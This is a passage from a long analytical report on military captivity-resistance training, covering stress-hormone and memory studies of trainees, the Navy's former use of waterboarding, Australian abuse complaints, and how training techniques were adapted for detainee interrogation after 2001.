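Swedish instructors go further and covertly help trainees who are struggling. They stay hostile and in character but offer an obvious opening for one of the methods taught the week before, for instance by returning to a question that the trainee could easily deflect. If the trainee takes the opening, the method succeeds. Instructors guide trainees through the interrogation in this way, except for those who fail completely.

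Instructors covertly adjust the difficulty to help trainees succeed, because the exercise is supposed to build confidence and a trainee who fails a terrifying interrogation may learn the wrong lesson. The help has to be hidden for the success to feel earned. Trainees believe they can pass or fail, which adds to the stress.

If instructors make a ploy easier until the trainee passes, his pass is weak evidence of how well he can resist. It may also leave him overconfident, because a real interrogator will not offer an opening on purpose. Giving this help is easier to justify when teaching trainees to use a method than when testing whether they have mastered it.

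### Release and debriefing

The end of the PREAL exercise was unmistakable. Guards gathered the trainees facing the controller and removed their hoods. The controller gave a speech with good and bad examples of their behaviour, then had them turn to face an American flag while the national anthem played. Lessons began later with a 15- to 20-minute video in which every trainee appeared. The editors had to leave out anything that would unduly embarrass a trainee or make others seriously doubt their ability to resist.

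The US Army manual recommends a general debriefing and a separate conversation between each trainee and an instructor. It also recommends that members of the same unit discuss how they reacted, which tactics worked, and how they would treat a comrade who confessed or informed on a friend, including whether they would forgive him. A unit that has settled these questions beforehand may find it easier to take such a comrade back.

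Debriefing is especially important after covert help because trainees who do not know which successes were their own cannot judge what they still need to practise. It is also a chance to explain the exercise's limits. According to the manual, trainees can learn to resist psychological interrogation but not torture, and even a two-week exercise cannot give them a complete understanding of captivity.

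### The Swedish test of whether it is stressful enough

After the Swedish school gave up physical force, it worried that the course might have become too mild to work, because trainees can reduce psychological stress by reminding themselves that they are only in an exercise. The school therefore started an evaluation, which Wisén and colleagues later turned into a scientific study.

The study covered all 53 trainees, one of them a woman, on three consecutive courses. Most were from the Air Force. Group A entered captivity short of food and sleep, after evading instructors in a small Swedish town and spending several hours in a heat chamber. Group B was rested and fed. Group C was also rested, but its members had volunteered for a longer course for survival instructors and had gotten to know one another. None of them had been through captivity training before.

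The researchers measured cortisol in saliva on an ordinary lecture day the week before and again after four of the ploys. The table shows their summary of total cortisol over each period. The change is the average for trainees with complete samples.

| Group | Trainees | Condition at capture | Lecture day | Captivity | Change |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | Exhausted | 34.0 | 42.7 | +8.7 |
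| B | 23 | Rested | 18.6 | 30.4 | +13.4 |
| C (instructor course) | 10 | Rested | 17.9 | 15.7 | −2.3 |

The increases in groups A and B were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.0004), while the small fall in group C was not (p = 0.60). The lecture-day figures included the natural peak on waking, which the captivity samples missed, so the comparison probably understates the effect of captivity.

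Group C's result could mean that people are less stressed when they know one another and are willing to be there. But the group had only ten members, and the researchers suspected a measurement error because the group's first reading was unusually low. Assignment to the groups was also not random, and group C differed from the others in several ways.

Wisén and colleagues suggest that exhausting trainees beforehand might intensify the stress, since group A had the highest cortisol. Their figures give this little support, because group A's level was already nearly twice group B's on the lecture day and rose less during captivity. Exhaustion could make the training less useful, because people learn less when short of sleep.

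The study shows that captivity without physical force can still be stressful, at least for most trainees. It does not establish that the stress was "sufficient", because the researchers accepted any rise in cortisol clearly beyond normal daily variation as enough, and nobody knows how much cortisol, if any, goes with better resistance later. They also did not measure whether trainees left more confident, which is the purpose of the stress.

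The researchers also expected captivity to slow the trainees' thinking. On the lecture day and right after the exercise, trainees took three reaction-time tests on a tablet. In the simplest, they touched a dot as soon as it appeared. In the others, they chose between symbols or avoided responding to the wrong colour. None of the three groups' results changed significantly.

During the ploys, however, instructors saw trainees struggle to recall the methods they had learned only a week earlier, and several froze. One soldier was stuck for more than 45 minutes in a ploy that usually took less than ten, despite the instructors' hints. The researchers suggest that thinking suffers while the threat is present and recovers as soon as it ends. Alternatively, tapping a dot quickly may be too simple a task to reveal the problem, since a prisoner has to remember a plan and choose what to say. The instructors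 did not score performance in each ploy, so the study cannot show whether the trainees with the most cortisol also resisted worst.

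## What mock captivity does to body, memory and judgement

Instructors at American survival schools score how each trainee handles interrogation, and for more than two decades researchers have compared those scores with trainees' blood and saliva samples. This lets them test whether the most stressed trainees resist worst, which the Swedish study could not do. The results conflict, partly because most of the studies are very small.

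### The stress response

Within seconds of a threat, nerves and the adrenal glands release noradrenaline and adrenaline, which speed up the heart and tighten blood vessels. Over the next few minutes, the brain prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which makes more energy available. This helps in an emergency, but if cortisol stays high, it may impair decision-making and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

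Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule, seems to limit the stress response. Jones, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between salivary neuropeptide Y and performance under stress*, explain that nerves release it with noradrenaline and that it then limits the release of more noradrenaline. In the brain, it counteracts the hormone that triggers the release of cortisol. Someone with plenty of neuropeptide Y might therefore react strongly to a threat but calm down soon afterwards.

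Mock interrogation produces a very strong stress reaction. For *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* (2014), Lieberman, Thompson and colleagues monitored 78 sailors and Marines at the Navy's school in Maine. Their heart rates averaged 80 beats per minute during the classroom week, and peaked at an average of 167 in the first interrogation and 174 in the second. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the rise, but 170 is typical of hard exercise. On a mood questionnaire, tension and confusion rose to nearly five times their classroom levels. The study tested whether tyrosine, a dietary supplement, would reduce the stress, but its only effect was to make trainees angrier.

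Cortisol was higher after both interrogations than at the same time of day in the classroom week. By the next morning, with captivity nearly over, the difference was no longer significant. According to *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013), survival-school interrogation raises cortisol and noradrenaline more than a first skydive or a first night landing on an aircraft carrier does. *An Examination of Subjective and Objective Measures of Stress in Tactical Populations* reports a rise in cortisol in all sixteen studies that measured it, which covered firefighting and military selection as well as captivity, so some rise is to be expected.

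Neuropeptide Y is less predictable. *Plasma neuropeptide-Y concentrations in humans exposed to military survival training* reports that it rose under stress. A day after the course, it was back to normal in Special Forces soldiers but below normal in other soldiers. Szivak, Lee and colleagues, in *Adrenal Stress and Physical Performance During Military Survival Training*, studied 20 men on a Navy course and found no significant rise during the stress, but a drop the day after.

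### Thinking during captivity

Suurd Ralph, Vartanian and colleagues (2017) measured each trainee's hormones, mood and thinking in *The effects of captivity survival training on mood, dissociation, PTSD symptoms*. Lieberman, Farina and colleagues did the same in *Cognitive function, stress hormones, heart rate and nutritional status during simulated captivity*. Lieberman's team tested 60 male soldiers at the US Army's school immediately after mock interrogations. The soldiers did worse than before captivity on sustained attention, working memory and grammatical reasoning (judging whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of letters). They had partly recovered by the end of the course.

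The soldiers also reacted more slowly on a simple test in which they pressed a button whenever a signal appeared. The Swedish trainees had not slowed down on similar tests, perhaps because they took them after captivity rather than during it.

The effects of a longer ordeal may outlast it. *Information Processing Changes Following Extended Stress* (Harris, Hancock and Harris, 2005) compared trainees before and after a week in the field at a Navy survival school and found slower reactions and poorer spatial processing. Logical reasoning suffered most. None of these studies can separate the effects of fear from the effects of hunger and lost sleep, but a real prisoner would probably face all three.

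A prisoner needs reasoning and working memory to keep up a cover story, but much less of either to plead ignorance or repeat a fixed refusal. The impairment is therefore a reason to teach a few simple tactics, and it fits the experience of the Estonian trainees who could manage only controlled breathing when the stress was greatest.

### Does a stronger reaction mean worse resistance?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2001 study of 44 soldiers on a US Army course by the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues. They collected saliva and took blood from everyone five days before the interrogation, then took blood from 21 randomly chosen soldiers just afterwards and from the other 23 a day later. Jones, Smith and colleagues (2022) report in *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* that soldiers with more cortisol in response to the interrogation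 got better scores from their instructors (r = 0.45), as did those with more neuropeptide Y (r = 0.58). Soldiers who reported more dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, got worse scores (r = −0.49).

These correlations are strong for this kind of research. Squaring them gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about a fifth for cortisol and a third for neuropeptide Y. But the neuropeptide Y result presumably rests on the 21 soldiers who gave blood straight after the interrogation. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong.

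It is also unclear what the instructors were scoring. The full data are not public, but Jones and colleagues say the score reflected how interesting a soldier's behaviour was to the interrogator, which was meant to indicate mental clarity. This is an odd measure of resistance, because a lucid and interesting prisoner may be managing the interrogator skilfully or giving a great deal away.

Even a precise correlation between hormone levels and better scores would not show that the hormones helped. The researchers measured the hormones after the interrogation had begun, so the soldiers' performance may have affected them. Soldiers who try harder may put their bodies under more strain, and an interrogator may press harder on someone who is resisting well. Experience could also explain the correlation, if seasoned soldiers both perform better and release more neuropeptide Y. The researchers also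 measured several hormones, personality traits and symptoms, and the more relationships they examined in a small group, the more likely some were to look strong by chance.

Later studies gave mixed results. In 2004 Morgan's team studied 25 Navy trainees, whose instructors rated their skills and problem-solving from 0 to 4. This time the trainees with more cortisol did worse. DHEA-S, another adrenal hormone, is thought to offset some of cortisol's effects, and trainees with more of it relative to their cortisol did better. But in a 2007 study of 19 Navy trainees, a higher ratio of DHEA-S to cortisol was associated with better performance in an easier captivity exercise and worse performance in a harder one.

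Differences in scoring and chance are enough to explain why these results conflict. It may also be true that stress helps up to a point and then does harm, but this explanation can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, and nobody has tested it by varying the stress of an interrogation and comparing the scores. A much larger study of 800 Special Forces candidates found that those with more cortisol in a blood sample taken at the start were more likely to be selected, but the relationship was weak.

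Two Navy studies avoided the timing problem by measuring trainees' heart rhythms about a week before captivity. Trainees with lower vagal tone, the vagus nerve's calming influence on the heart, later scored better in mock captivity. Combat divers with lower vagal tone also did better in a night-time navigation test, though not in a written exam. These results raise doubts about programmes that use biofeedback to make the heartbeat more variable, which usually indicates higher vagal tone. But the three groups had only 20, 16 and 18 members.

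The latest study of neuropeptide Y, by Jones and colleagues in 2026, involved British police firearms officers rather than prisoners. Fifteen officers had to pass a shooting test to stay on a selection course. Thirteen gave usable saliva samples an hour before the test, and those with more neuropeptide Y shot better (r = 0.71). This is encouraging because the researchers had predicted the result and took the samples before the test. However, every officer scored between 92 and 100 per cent, so the correlation concerns small differences among excellent shots. Neuropeptide Y was also not significantly higher before the test than on an ordinary training day, so the officers with more of it may have had more all the time, rather than in response to stress.

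Dissociation is more consistently linked to poorer performance. The 2001 and 2004 studies found this link, as did a study of 56 Norwegian naval trainees and a 2014 study of 335 American ones. Only the 2007 study of 19 people found no relationship. In the Norwegian study, independent experts rated how strictly trainees followed the rules on disclosure and how well they controlled their body language. These ratings are closer to measuring resistance than most of the American scores. Trainees who had dissociated after a mild stressor also tended to do so after captivity, so instructors might be able to identify in advance some of those who will struggle.

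Some people detach themselves on purpose to get through an ordeal. In the 2014 study, dissociation was associated with worse performance whether it was deliberate or spontaneous, and whether or not the trainees thought it had helped. A trainee who feels detached is probably following the questions less closely, but doing badly may also make someone feel detached. Dissociation may still make captivity more bearable.

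### Remembering the interrogator

Survival schools are unusually good places to study memory of frightening events, because the staff know what happened. In an experiment that Morgan's team published in 2004, 509 trainees tried to identify the people who had held and questioned them about a day earlier. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025), 30 per cent picked the right person from a line-up after high stress, against 62 per cent after low stress. When trainees looked at photographs one at a time, the figures rose to 49 and 76 per cent. Trainees who were certain were no more accurate than those who had doubts.

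In 2013 Morgan and colleagues reported on the effect of also giving trainees false information. Each of the 861 Navy and Marine trainees spent about half an hour alone with an interrogator in a lit room and had to maintain eye contact throughout. About 36 hours later they described the interrogator and looked at nine photographs. The researchers told them that the interrogator might not be pictured, and none of the photographs showed anyone who had interrogated them.

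The experiment included several kinds of misinformation. Some trainees answered a questionnaire that presupposed false details, such as by asking them to describe the telephone in the interrogation room. Others were in their isolation cells, about an hour after their interrogation, when a visitor showed them a photograph of a stranger and asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. The visitor never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. The table compares these trainees with a control group of 158 who received no false information.

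| False report | Control group | Misled group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interrogator wore glasses | 2.5% | 20% |
| Telephone in the room | 10% | 98% |
| Wrong details of the uniform | 22% | 85% |
| Interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| Picked a wrong person from the photographs | 53% | 91% |

Even without misinformation, more than half the trainees identified an innocent person. Of those who had seen a photograph of a stranger, about three-quarters picked him as their interrogator, compared with 8 per cent of the control group. Dissociation made no difference to how easily trainees were misled.

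The questionnaire results may overstate how far memory itself changed. An exhausted trainee who reads "Describe the telephone" may assume there was one and go along with the question. The uniform question offered only two descriptions, both presumably wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell altered memories from altered beliefs. The photograph results are stronger evidence, because the later questions were neutral and trainees could say their interrogator was not there.

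Trainees remembered broad features better than fine ones. All of them correctly recalled the interrogator's sex and 72 per cent recalled the height, but most were wrong about eye colour and hair colour. Everyone who misjudged the height overestimated it. The researchers had no explanation for this, but it may be because the rules required trainees to bend their knees to keep their heads lower than the interrogator's.

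An interrogator could exploit this unreliability by insisting that a prisoner has already admitted something. An exhausted prisoner might be unsure whether he had, and might see little point in still withholding it. The experiments tested trainees' memory of the interrogator, not of their own answers, so nobody knows how well this would work. Courses could still teach trainees to treat such claims as a tactic and to avoid stories whose details they would have to remember.

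The same problem affects learning from the exercise, because a trainee who misremembers an interrogation may draw the wrong lesson from it. Instructors could make this worse. Morgan and colleagues also showed trainees a video of a propaganda lecture they had attended in the camp, doctored so that the staff carried weapons. Later, 11 per cent of trainees reported weapons at the lecture if the staff in the video were strangers, compared with 51 per cent if they were familiar instructors. Familiar instructors also lead the debriefing, so it would help if they asked trainees what they remember before telling them what happened, and checked the answers against a log or recording.

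### Who resists well

The most direct attempt to measure resistance is *The Relationship Between Locus of Control and Resistance* (Hutchins and Estey, 1978), a study of 197 men at the Navy's survival school in San Diego. It examined whether resistance depends on locus of control, which is whether people think that they control what happens to them or that luck and other people do. Former prisoners from the Vietnam War had suggested that it does.

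Each trainee filled in a 46-item questionnaire and then went through two interrogations. In the "soft sell", a friendly interrogator tried to talk information out of him. In the "hard sell", the interrogator used controlled coercion, with a second instructor playing a "goon". Instructors rated resistance from 1 (most compliant) to 25 (most resistant). Hutchins and Estey checked the scale by having other instructors rate videotaped sessions, and the ratings agreed closely. This makes the scale much more informative than the secret scores in later studies, although different schools might score a firm refusal and a clever evasion differently.

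Among the 90 officers, those who felt more in control of their personal lives resisted better, with correlations of 0.50 in the hard sell and 0.29 in the soft sell. The 107 enlisted men showed almost no such relationship. Hutchins and Estey thought officers cared more about their ratings because these might affect their careers. If so, the resistance score partly measured the desire for a good mark, which would not help a prisoner in a real camp.

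Hutchins and Estey then repeated the test on another 80 trainees. This was sensible because they had built the personal-control scale from questions that correlated with hard-sell performance in the first group, which tends to inflate a correlation. Among the 48 officers in the new group, the hard-sell correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant, while the soft-sell correlation rose to 0.45. They suggested that the summer heat might have changed the hard-sell results, but still concluded that a sense of control matters more as pressure increases. Together, the two samples instead suggest that a sense of control helps officers against friendly persuasion but has an uncertain effect under coercion.

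The study also used a questionnaire to test whether the course increased trainees' sense of control. Their scores moved 2.9 points towards greater control, compared with 1.4 points among 128 men on other Navy courses. Hutchins and Estey took this as evidence that the course was achieving its main aim of building confidence. But scores typically varied by about 16 points from one man to another, so the extra 1.5 points was only about a tenth of the usual difference. The trainees also answered about 19 hours after leaving the mock camp, when relief may have made them feel more capable.

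Later research has looked more at hardiness, a combination of commitment, a sense of control and a readiness to treat difficulties as challenges. Most of it concerns selection courses rather than interrogation. Among 1,138 American Special Forces candidates, each extra point on a hardiness scale was associated with about a 3.3 per cent higher chance of graduating. Hardiness also predicted who would finish a 250-kilometre Norwegian ski march, but it did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful applicants to an Australian special forces unit. Persistence probably helps in a long captivity as well as on a march, but a persistent person may still be easy to trick into talking.

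Experience may matter more than personality. In a study of 59 Dutch police officers, experience in a specialist arrest unit was the best predictor of good shooting under pressure, with personality second. The quicker recovery of neuropeptide Y in Special Forces soldiers could also result from experience, but these soldiers had passed a demanding selection process too. Researchers would have to follow people from before selection to separate the effects of experience and selection. Jones and colleagues found no single measure that predicted performance consistently across different military tasks, so a school would be unwise to use any one measure to decide who can be trusted to resist.

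### Measuring stress and measuring resistance

*A Z-score based method for comparing the relative sensitivity* compared 18 measures taken during survival training and found that mood ratings tracked the stress better than cognitive tests and most hormones. A school that only wants to know whether its course is stressful can therefore use the mood questionnaire, which takes less than five minutes, instead of blood samples.

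It is much harder to find out whether the course teaches people to resist. All nine studies of mock captivity in Jones and colleagues' review are observational, and they compare trainees with one another rather than with untrained people. They can show that trainees who dissociate do worse than their classmates, but not that anyone resists better after the course than before it.

A school could test this fairly simply by randomly choosing half of each class to be interrogated before the lessons and half after them, then having outside experts score recordings without knowing which group each trainee was in. Courses that already begin with a mock detention would need to change little. The scores should count what each trainee disclosed, including under friendly questioning, and the interrogators should not help anyone. The experiment would still measure resistance only a few days after the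 lessons, whereas a real capture might come years later.

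## How hard the training can be before it does harm

A harsher captivity course is more realistic but not necessarily better training. Trainees need enough pressure to prepare them, but too much can teach them that resistance is useless and may also damage their health. These harms are separate, because a trainee can finish an exercise healthy and still have learned to give in.

American schools aim for what the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Field Verification* (2010) calls "controlled realism". Instructors use physical pressure, within limits, to make students feel that their captivity is real. For years the services disagreed about where to set one of those limits.

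### The Navy's waterboard

In waterboarding, an interrogator pours water over a cloth on a person's face to make them feel that they are drowning. Until November 2007, the US Navy did this to some of its trainees. The Army, the Air Force and the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency (JPRA), which oversees American captivity training, forbade it at their schools. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) reports that the Navy limited instructors to two pints of water and let them leave the cloth in place for no more than 20 seconds. They could not aim the water at the nose or mouth, or press on the trainee's chest or stomach.

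Jerald Ogrisseg, the psychologist at the Air Force survival school from 1999 to 2002, watched the Navy use the waterboard in 2001. He saw no one physically injured, and medical staff were on hand. But he said in June 2008, at a hearing printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2009), that he would never have recommended it for training. The waterboard made students comply with the instructors' demands "100 percent of the time", and in debriefings they said they would probably comply with further demands if anyone brought them near it again. Ogrisseg thought this was incompatible with stress inoculation and more typical of a practice that produces learned helplessness.

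Air Force colonel Brendan Clare made the same case in a 2007 internal memo. He wrote that waterboarding left students "psychologically defeated" and made it hard for them to develop hardiness, according to HuffPost's *The Military Banned Waterboarding Trainees Because It Was Too Brutal*. The Navy's school in San Diego, the last to use the waterboard, stopped using it later that year.

Ogrisseg's students expected to give in again after the waterboard, which suggests that they had learned to expect defeat rather than how to recover from it. A defender of the waterboard could otherwise argue that an exercise that defeats everyone lets students practise recovering, since American doctrine expects prisoners to give in under enough coercion and then recover.

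He did not say how many students he had observed, and he had no comparison of how well waterboarded students and others resisted later. Still, if everyone fails an exercise, trainees cannot learn from it which responses work, and instructors cannot tell who is good at resisting.

### What learned helplessness is

The theory that Ogrisseg relied on comes from experiments on dogs. In 1967 the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier put dogs in harnesses and gave them electric shocks. Some dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these dogs was paired with another that received the same shocks but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks.

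A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks almost never escaped, compared with one of the eight that had received no shocks and none of the eight that had been able to stop them. Since the partners had received identical shocks, the difference between them must have come from whether they had control, not from the amount of pain.

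In a further experiment, dogs that had learned to jump the barrier before receiving inescapable shocks kept jumping it afterwards. Early success seems to have protected them, which supports the Swedish practice of covertly helping trainees to succeed.

Psychologists have since revised the theory twice. In 1978 Seligman, Lyn Abramson and John Teasdale argued that people's reactions to failure depend on how they explain it. A trainee who thinks "nobody could hold out against that" may remain confident in other situations, while one who thinks "I am weak" may give up in all of them. If so, what instructors say in the debriefing could matter as much as the interrogation itself.

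In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original account of learned helplessness. Later research, mostly on rats, had convinced them that passivity is the brain's unlearned reaction to prolonged harm. Animals instead learn that they have control, and this learning holds the passivity back, even during later stress that they cannot control. Rats differ greatly from soldiers, but if the same is true of people, a course has to give trainees repeated experience of actions that work, not just avoid teaching helplessness.

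The waterboard may not have produced learned helplessness in any of these senses. The students Ogrisseg described expected to comply near a waterboard, which could simply be a strong fear of that one thing. Learned helplessness would mean that they also stopped trying in interrogations where they could have succeeded. Clare's memo implies this, but neither man described a test of it. Even a fear of the waterboard alone would be a poor result for a resistance course, since it would give a captor with a waterboard an advantage.

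### How many trainees react badly

Ogrisseg also supplied the best public figures on how students cope with the ordinary Air Force course, which never included the waterboard. The figures come from the school's annual risk reports and cover roughly 14,000 students. About 600 of them (4.3 per cent) had an adverse psychological reaction during training, and the psychology staff persuaded 96.8 per cent of those students to finish. The remaining 19 or so, 0.14 per cent of all students, could not complete the course because of psychological problems that arose during it.

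The 0.14 per cent figure does not measure the rate of harm, because a student can finish a course and still be harmed by it, and one who leaves may feel well again within days. The 4.3 per cent is a better guide to how many students visibly struggled. But Ogrisseg did not define an adverse reaction, and students whose careers depended on the course had a reason to hide one.

The figures also describe unusually healthy people. The services screen recruits for certain disorders when they join, and military doctors examine students again before they travel to a survival school. Most schools then give new arrivals a questionnaire. Staff use the results to exclude some people, exempt others from particular pressures, and give early help to those who may need it.

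Students had three debriefings, two of them with the psychology staff. Ogrisseg believed that discussing the training in a group reduced the risk that a "dramatic" experience would become a "traumatic" one. This may be right, but every student was debriefed, so we cannot tell from the school's figures whether the debriefings helped.

There is much less evidence on lasting effects. Ogrisseg told the senators that few students complained afterwards, and he concluded that long-term harm was probably minimal. He added that the school did not routinely survey students in later years to confirm this. His original memo, from July 2002, had called any long-term effects "certainly minimal", but the evidence supports only his later, more cautious wording. If one student in 200 became ill years later, that would be 70 of the 14,000, and the school might not have heard from any of them.

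### Harm that appears later

The British government gave a similar reassurance in 1976, when the defence minister William Rodgers told Parliament in a written answer that no case had come to light in 16 years where resistance training "has been shown to have permanent ill effects" (Hansard, 1976). He said service personnel had regular medical examinations and a thorough one before leaving the service. Between 143 and 319 people had volunteered for the training in each of the previous four years.

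This evidence is weak for much the same reason as the American figures. A routine examination might easily miss nightmares or panic, especially if the patient didn't connect them with a secret course. PTSD became an official diagnosis in the United States only in 1980. The examinations also could not detect an illness that began after someone left the forces.

Australia has investigated more thoroughly and found people who say the training harmed them for years. In November 2016 the Senate ordered an inquiry into the training methods and the mental health of past trainees (Parliament of Australia, *Referral and conduct of inquiry*, 2017). Current and former personnel told the inquiry that they were living with debilitating physical and psychological effects of courses in the 1990s (Parliament of Australia, *Conclusion and recommendations*). The committee worried that many more might have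 become ill long after training and never sought help. It recommended that the Department of Defence search its records, find every past trainee and tell them what treatment was available.

The Australian Department of Defence now tells past trainees how to request their records and directs those with health problems to the veterans' department for treatment and compensation. This makes help easier to get, but it does not mean the government accepts that the training caused a particular person's illness.

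*Mock executions, water torture and rape* (Shorten, 2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints of abuse in the forces, received 65 complaints about resistance training between 1976 and 2012. In 57 cases, the Ombudsman found that the most serious kind of abuse had probably happened and that Defence had not responded properly. It recommended the maximum payment of A$50,000 in each of those cases and A$25,000 in two others, a total of A$2.9 million. Defence accepted the findings. The accounts given to the Ombudsman included mock executions, water torture, sexual humiliation and, in some cases, rape. More than 200 current and former personnel were preparing a class action.

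Defence has acknowledged the experiences of people harmed by "earlier versions" of the training, and maintains that the course is voluntary and closely supervised. But *ADF acknowledges interrogation training abuse claims in wake of Ombudsman findings* (Shorten) describes a more recent allegation. A former infantry soldier alleges that 72 hours with little food, water or sleep in 2019 led to hallucinations and self-harm, and later to PTSD. The government denied the allegations and eventually settled the case for an undisclosed sum. Defence overhauled the course in about 2022.

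The Australian cases are strong evidence that captivity training can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often it does, because the number of people who took the courses is not public and those who suffered most are the most likely to complain. Some of the harm came from sexual assault, which is a crime and would not be part of any syllabus, and some came from sleep deprivation and stress positions, which have been ordinary methods in several countries. Better supervision could prevent the assaults, but preventing the other harm might require a gentler course.

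Only a long-term study could separate the effects of the training from those of combat and the other dangers to health that special forces soldiers face. It would follow trainees for years alongside similar soldiers who had not taken the course. Shorten reports that an Australian royal commission on suicide among military personnel and veterans heard evidence about the training in 2022 and found a lack of independent research on its long-term effects and effectiveness.

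The Senate committee identified two features that Australia could change without waiting for such a study. Australia's practical course lasted up to 96 hours, while the committee had heard that Britain limited its equivalent to 48 hours because of the risk of psychological harm. Australia also held the course straight after special forces training, when participants were already exhausted. The Swedish results suggest that a course can be stressful without lasting four days or starting with exhausted trainees. Defenders of the longer course would have to show that trainees learn something from the extra days.

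### How instructors drift into cruelty

American survival-school psychologists call it "behavioural drift" when a role-player gradually goes beyond the planned treatment. An instructor may become so absorbed in playing an interrogator that he starts to see the students as real prisoners. Morgan Banks, the Army's senior survival-school psychologist, warned in 2002 that it was "extremely easy" for instructors to get out of hand and injure students, even though both were American soldiers. He said injuries happened despite all the safeguards.

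Playing an interrogator encourages instructors to drift toward harsher treatment. The role's apparent task is to make people talk, so an instructor can see a trainee's successful resistance as a personal defeat. Harsher treatment often gets a quick response, while the damage it does to the trainee's learning is harder to see.

The temptation is greater if the interrogators are also there to learn. *Additional Comments from Senator Jacqui Lambie* cites evidence that the Australian course also served as practice for army interrogators. A lawyer for many of the complainants told Shorten that some interrogators treated the exercise as a contest to see whether they could break people. He was speaking for one side of a dispute, but the conflict of interest is real, because an interrogator who is practising how to extract information succeeds when the trainee fails.

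American schools try to prevent drift in several ways. They screen instructors psychologically before hiring them and every year afterwards, and train them for nearly a year. Written rules limit how often, how long and how hard an instructor may apply a given pressure. Supervisors outside the role-play watch for signs that an instructor is losing perspective. After any incident, psychologists review what happened and may advise the school to retrain or discipline the instructor.

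The agreed phrase for stopping the exercise protects trainees only if they feel free to use it. Many Australian trainees believed they needed to finish the course to deploy or advance. The Senate committee found that some had consented only when they were exhausted or after the exercise had begun. It also doubted that anyone could give informed consent while the army withheld important details of the methods.

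Keeping the details secret makes the exercise more convincing to trainees. But a school can explain the types of pressure, the risks and how to stop without revealing when the guards will burst in. The committee recommended telling volunteers about the nature and risks of the training before they signed.

It also wanted independent specialists to screen trainees soon after the course, because it did not think psychologists who took part in the training were best placed to judge the results. The same objection applies to the American figures. Ogrisseg's main duty was to safeguard the training, and his staff treated the students, debriefed them and recorded how they reacted. An outsider might have counted differently, though that doesn't mean the numbers are wrong. In the mid-2000s, Australian officials considered inviting the Red Cross or Amnesty International to observe the training, but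 never did.

### From trainees to detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials began using the training's methods for real interrogations. In July 2002 a Pentagon lawyer asked JPRA for information about the techniques in its courses, and later confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse-engineer" them. JPRA's reply included a description of waterboarding that allowed up to 1.5 gallons of water, six times the Navy's limit. It also replaced the 20-second limit on keeping the cloth in place with "a short period of time" and left out the ban on pressing on the chest or stomach.

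JPRA's covering memo suggested that such techniques might be very effective at "inducing learned helplessness" in detainees, which its schools tried to avoid in students. Another document in the package warned that coercion could make prisoners more determined to resist and their answers less reliable. The package also contained Ogrisseg's memo on how rarely students suffered lasting harm.

Jay Bybee, who signed the Justice Department's legal opinions on interrogation in August 2002, said that one of them was informed by an assessment of the psychological effects of resistance training. The CIA waterboarded prisoners with a procedure adapted from the survival schools. In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, approved stress positions, the removal of clothing and other harsh methods for use at Guantánamo Bay. Later that month, two Navy survival instructors showed interrogators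 there how to slap detainees and put them in stress positions. Similar methods spread to Afghanistan and Iraq. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that JPRA's help had contributed to the abuse of detainees.

Ogrisseg told the Committee that he had written about students and would not stand by his conclusions if anyone applied them to detainees. Doctors had screened the students, whereas a detainee might arrive injured or ill. The students had volunteered, could stop the exercise and knew roughly when it would end, while a detainee could not end the imprisonment or know how long it would last. Instructors also wanted their students to succeed, and were less likely to mistreat their own comrades than interrogators were to mistreat foreigners.

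Several of these differences concern control, which was also the difference between the paired dogs in the 1967 experiment. A student and a detainee might receive the same slap or spend the same hours under a hood, but only the student could make it stop. Even a perfect safety record in training would therefore be weak evidence of the effect on a detainee.

The Air Force survival school had not routinely followed up its own students to check for long-term harm. Bruce Jessen, a former JPRA psychologist who later worked as an interrogation contractor, told the Committee that coercive techniques could be appropriate if they caused no long-term harm. He judged their long-term effects from forty years of use in survival schools, but he accepted that only long-term study could show what a technique did to a detainee.

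The Defense Department banned the use of survival-school techniques on anyone in its custody in October 2008, and the command responsible for the training repeated the ban in June 2009. That summer, the department's Inspector General found that the six service schools and JPRA's academy were all telling students at the end of the course that it had not qualified them to interrogate anyone.

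## Whether trained people resisted better in real captivity

In an ideal test of captivity training, a service would choose at random who took the practical course. If any of its people were later captured, researchers would compare how much trained and untrained prisoners of the same captor gave away. They would need evidence from witnesses or the captor's files, because former prisoners may not remember, or admit, what they disclosed.

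Nobody has tested whether trained people resist better in real captivity. Military services are reluctant to withhold training from people they are about to send into danger, and they give the most training to those most likely to be captured. Captors also seldom release their interrogation records.

Captures are also rare. Suppose half of untrained prisoners make a propaganda statement and training cuts this to 35 per cent, a valuable improvement. Researchers would need about 170 prisoners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hunter's *Prolonged Separation* (1977) reports that captors in Southeast Asia held only 766 Americans during the entire Vietnam War. No American war since has produced more than a few dozen prisoners.

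Most of the evidence therefore comes from Vietnam. The Center for Prisoner of War Studies in San Diego, where Hunter worked, followed the returned prisoners for years, partly to gather information for validating survival training. It also recruited a comparison group of Navy men, matched one for one with the former prisoners. Because these men had not been prisoners, the comparison could help show how captivity affects health, but not whether training helps a captive resist.

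The center closed in 1980. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, found that the center had left 34 computer tapes of data on the former prisoners, recorded between 1974 and 1978. Researchers had processed 19 of them and done some preliminary analysis, but nobody had followed it up.

### The survey of returned prisoners

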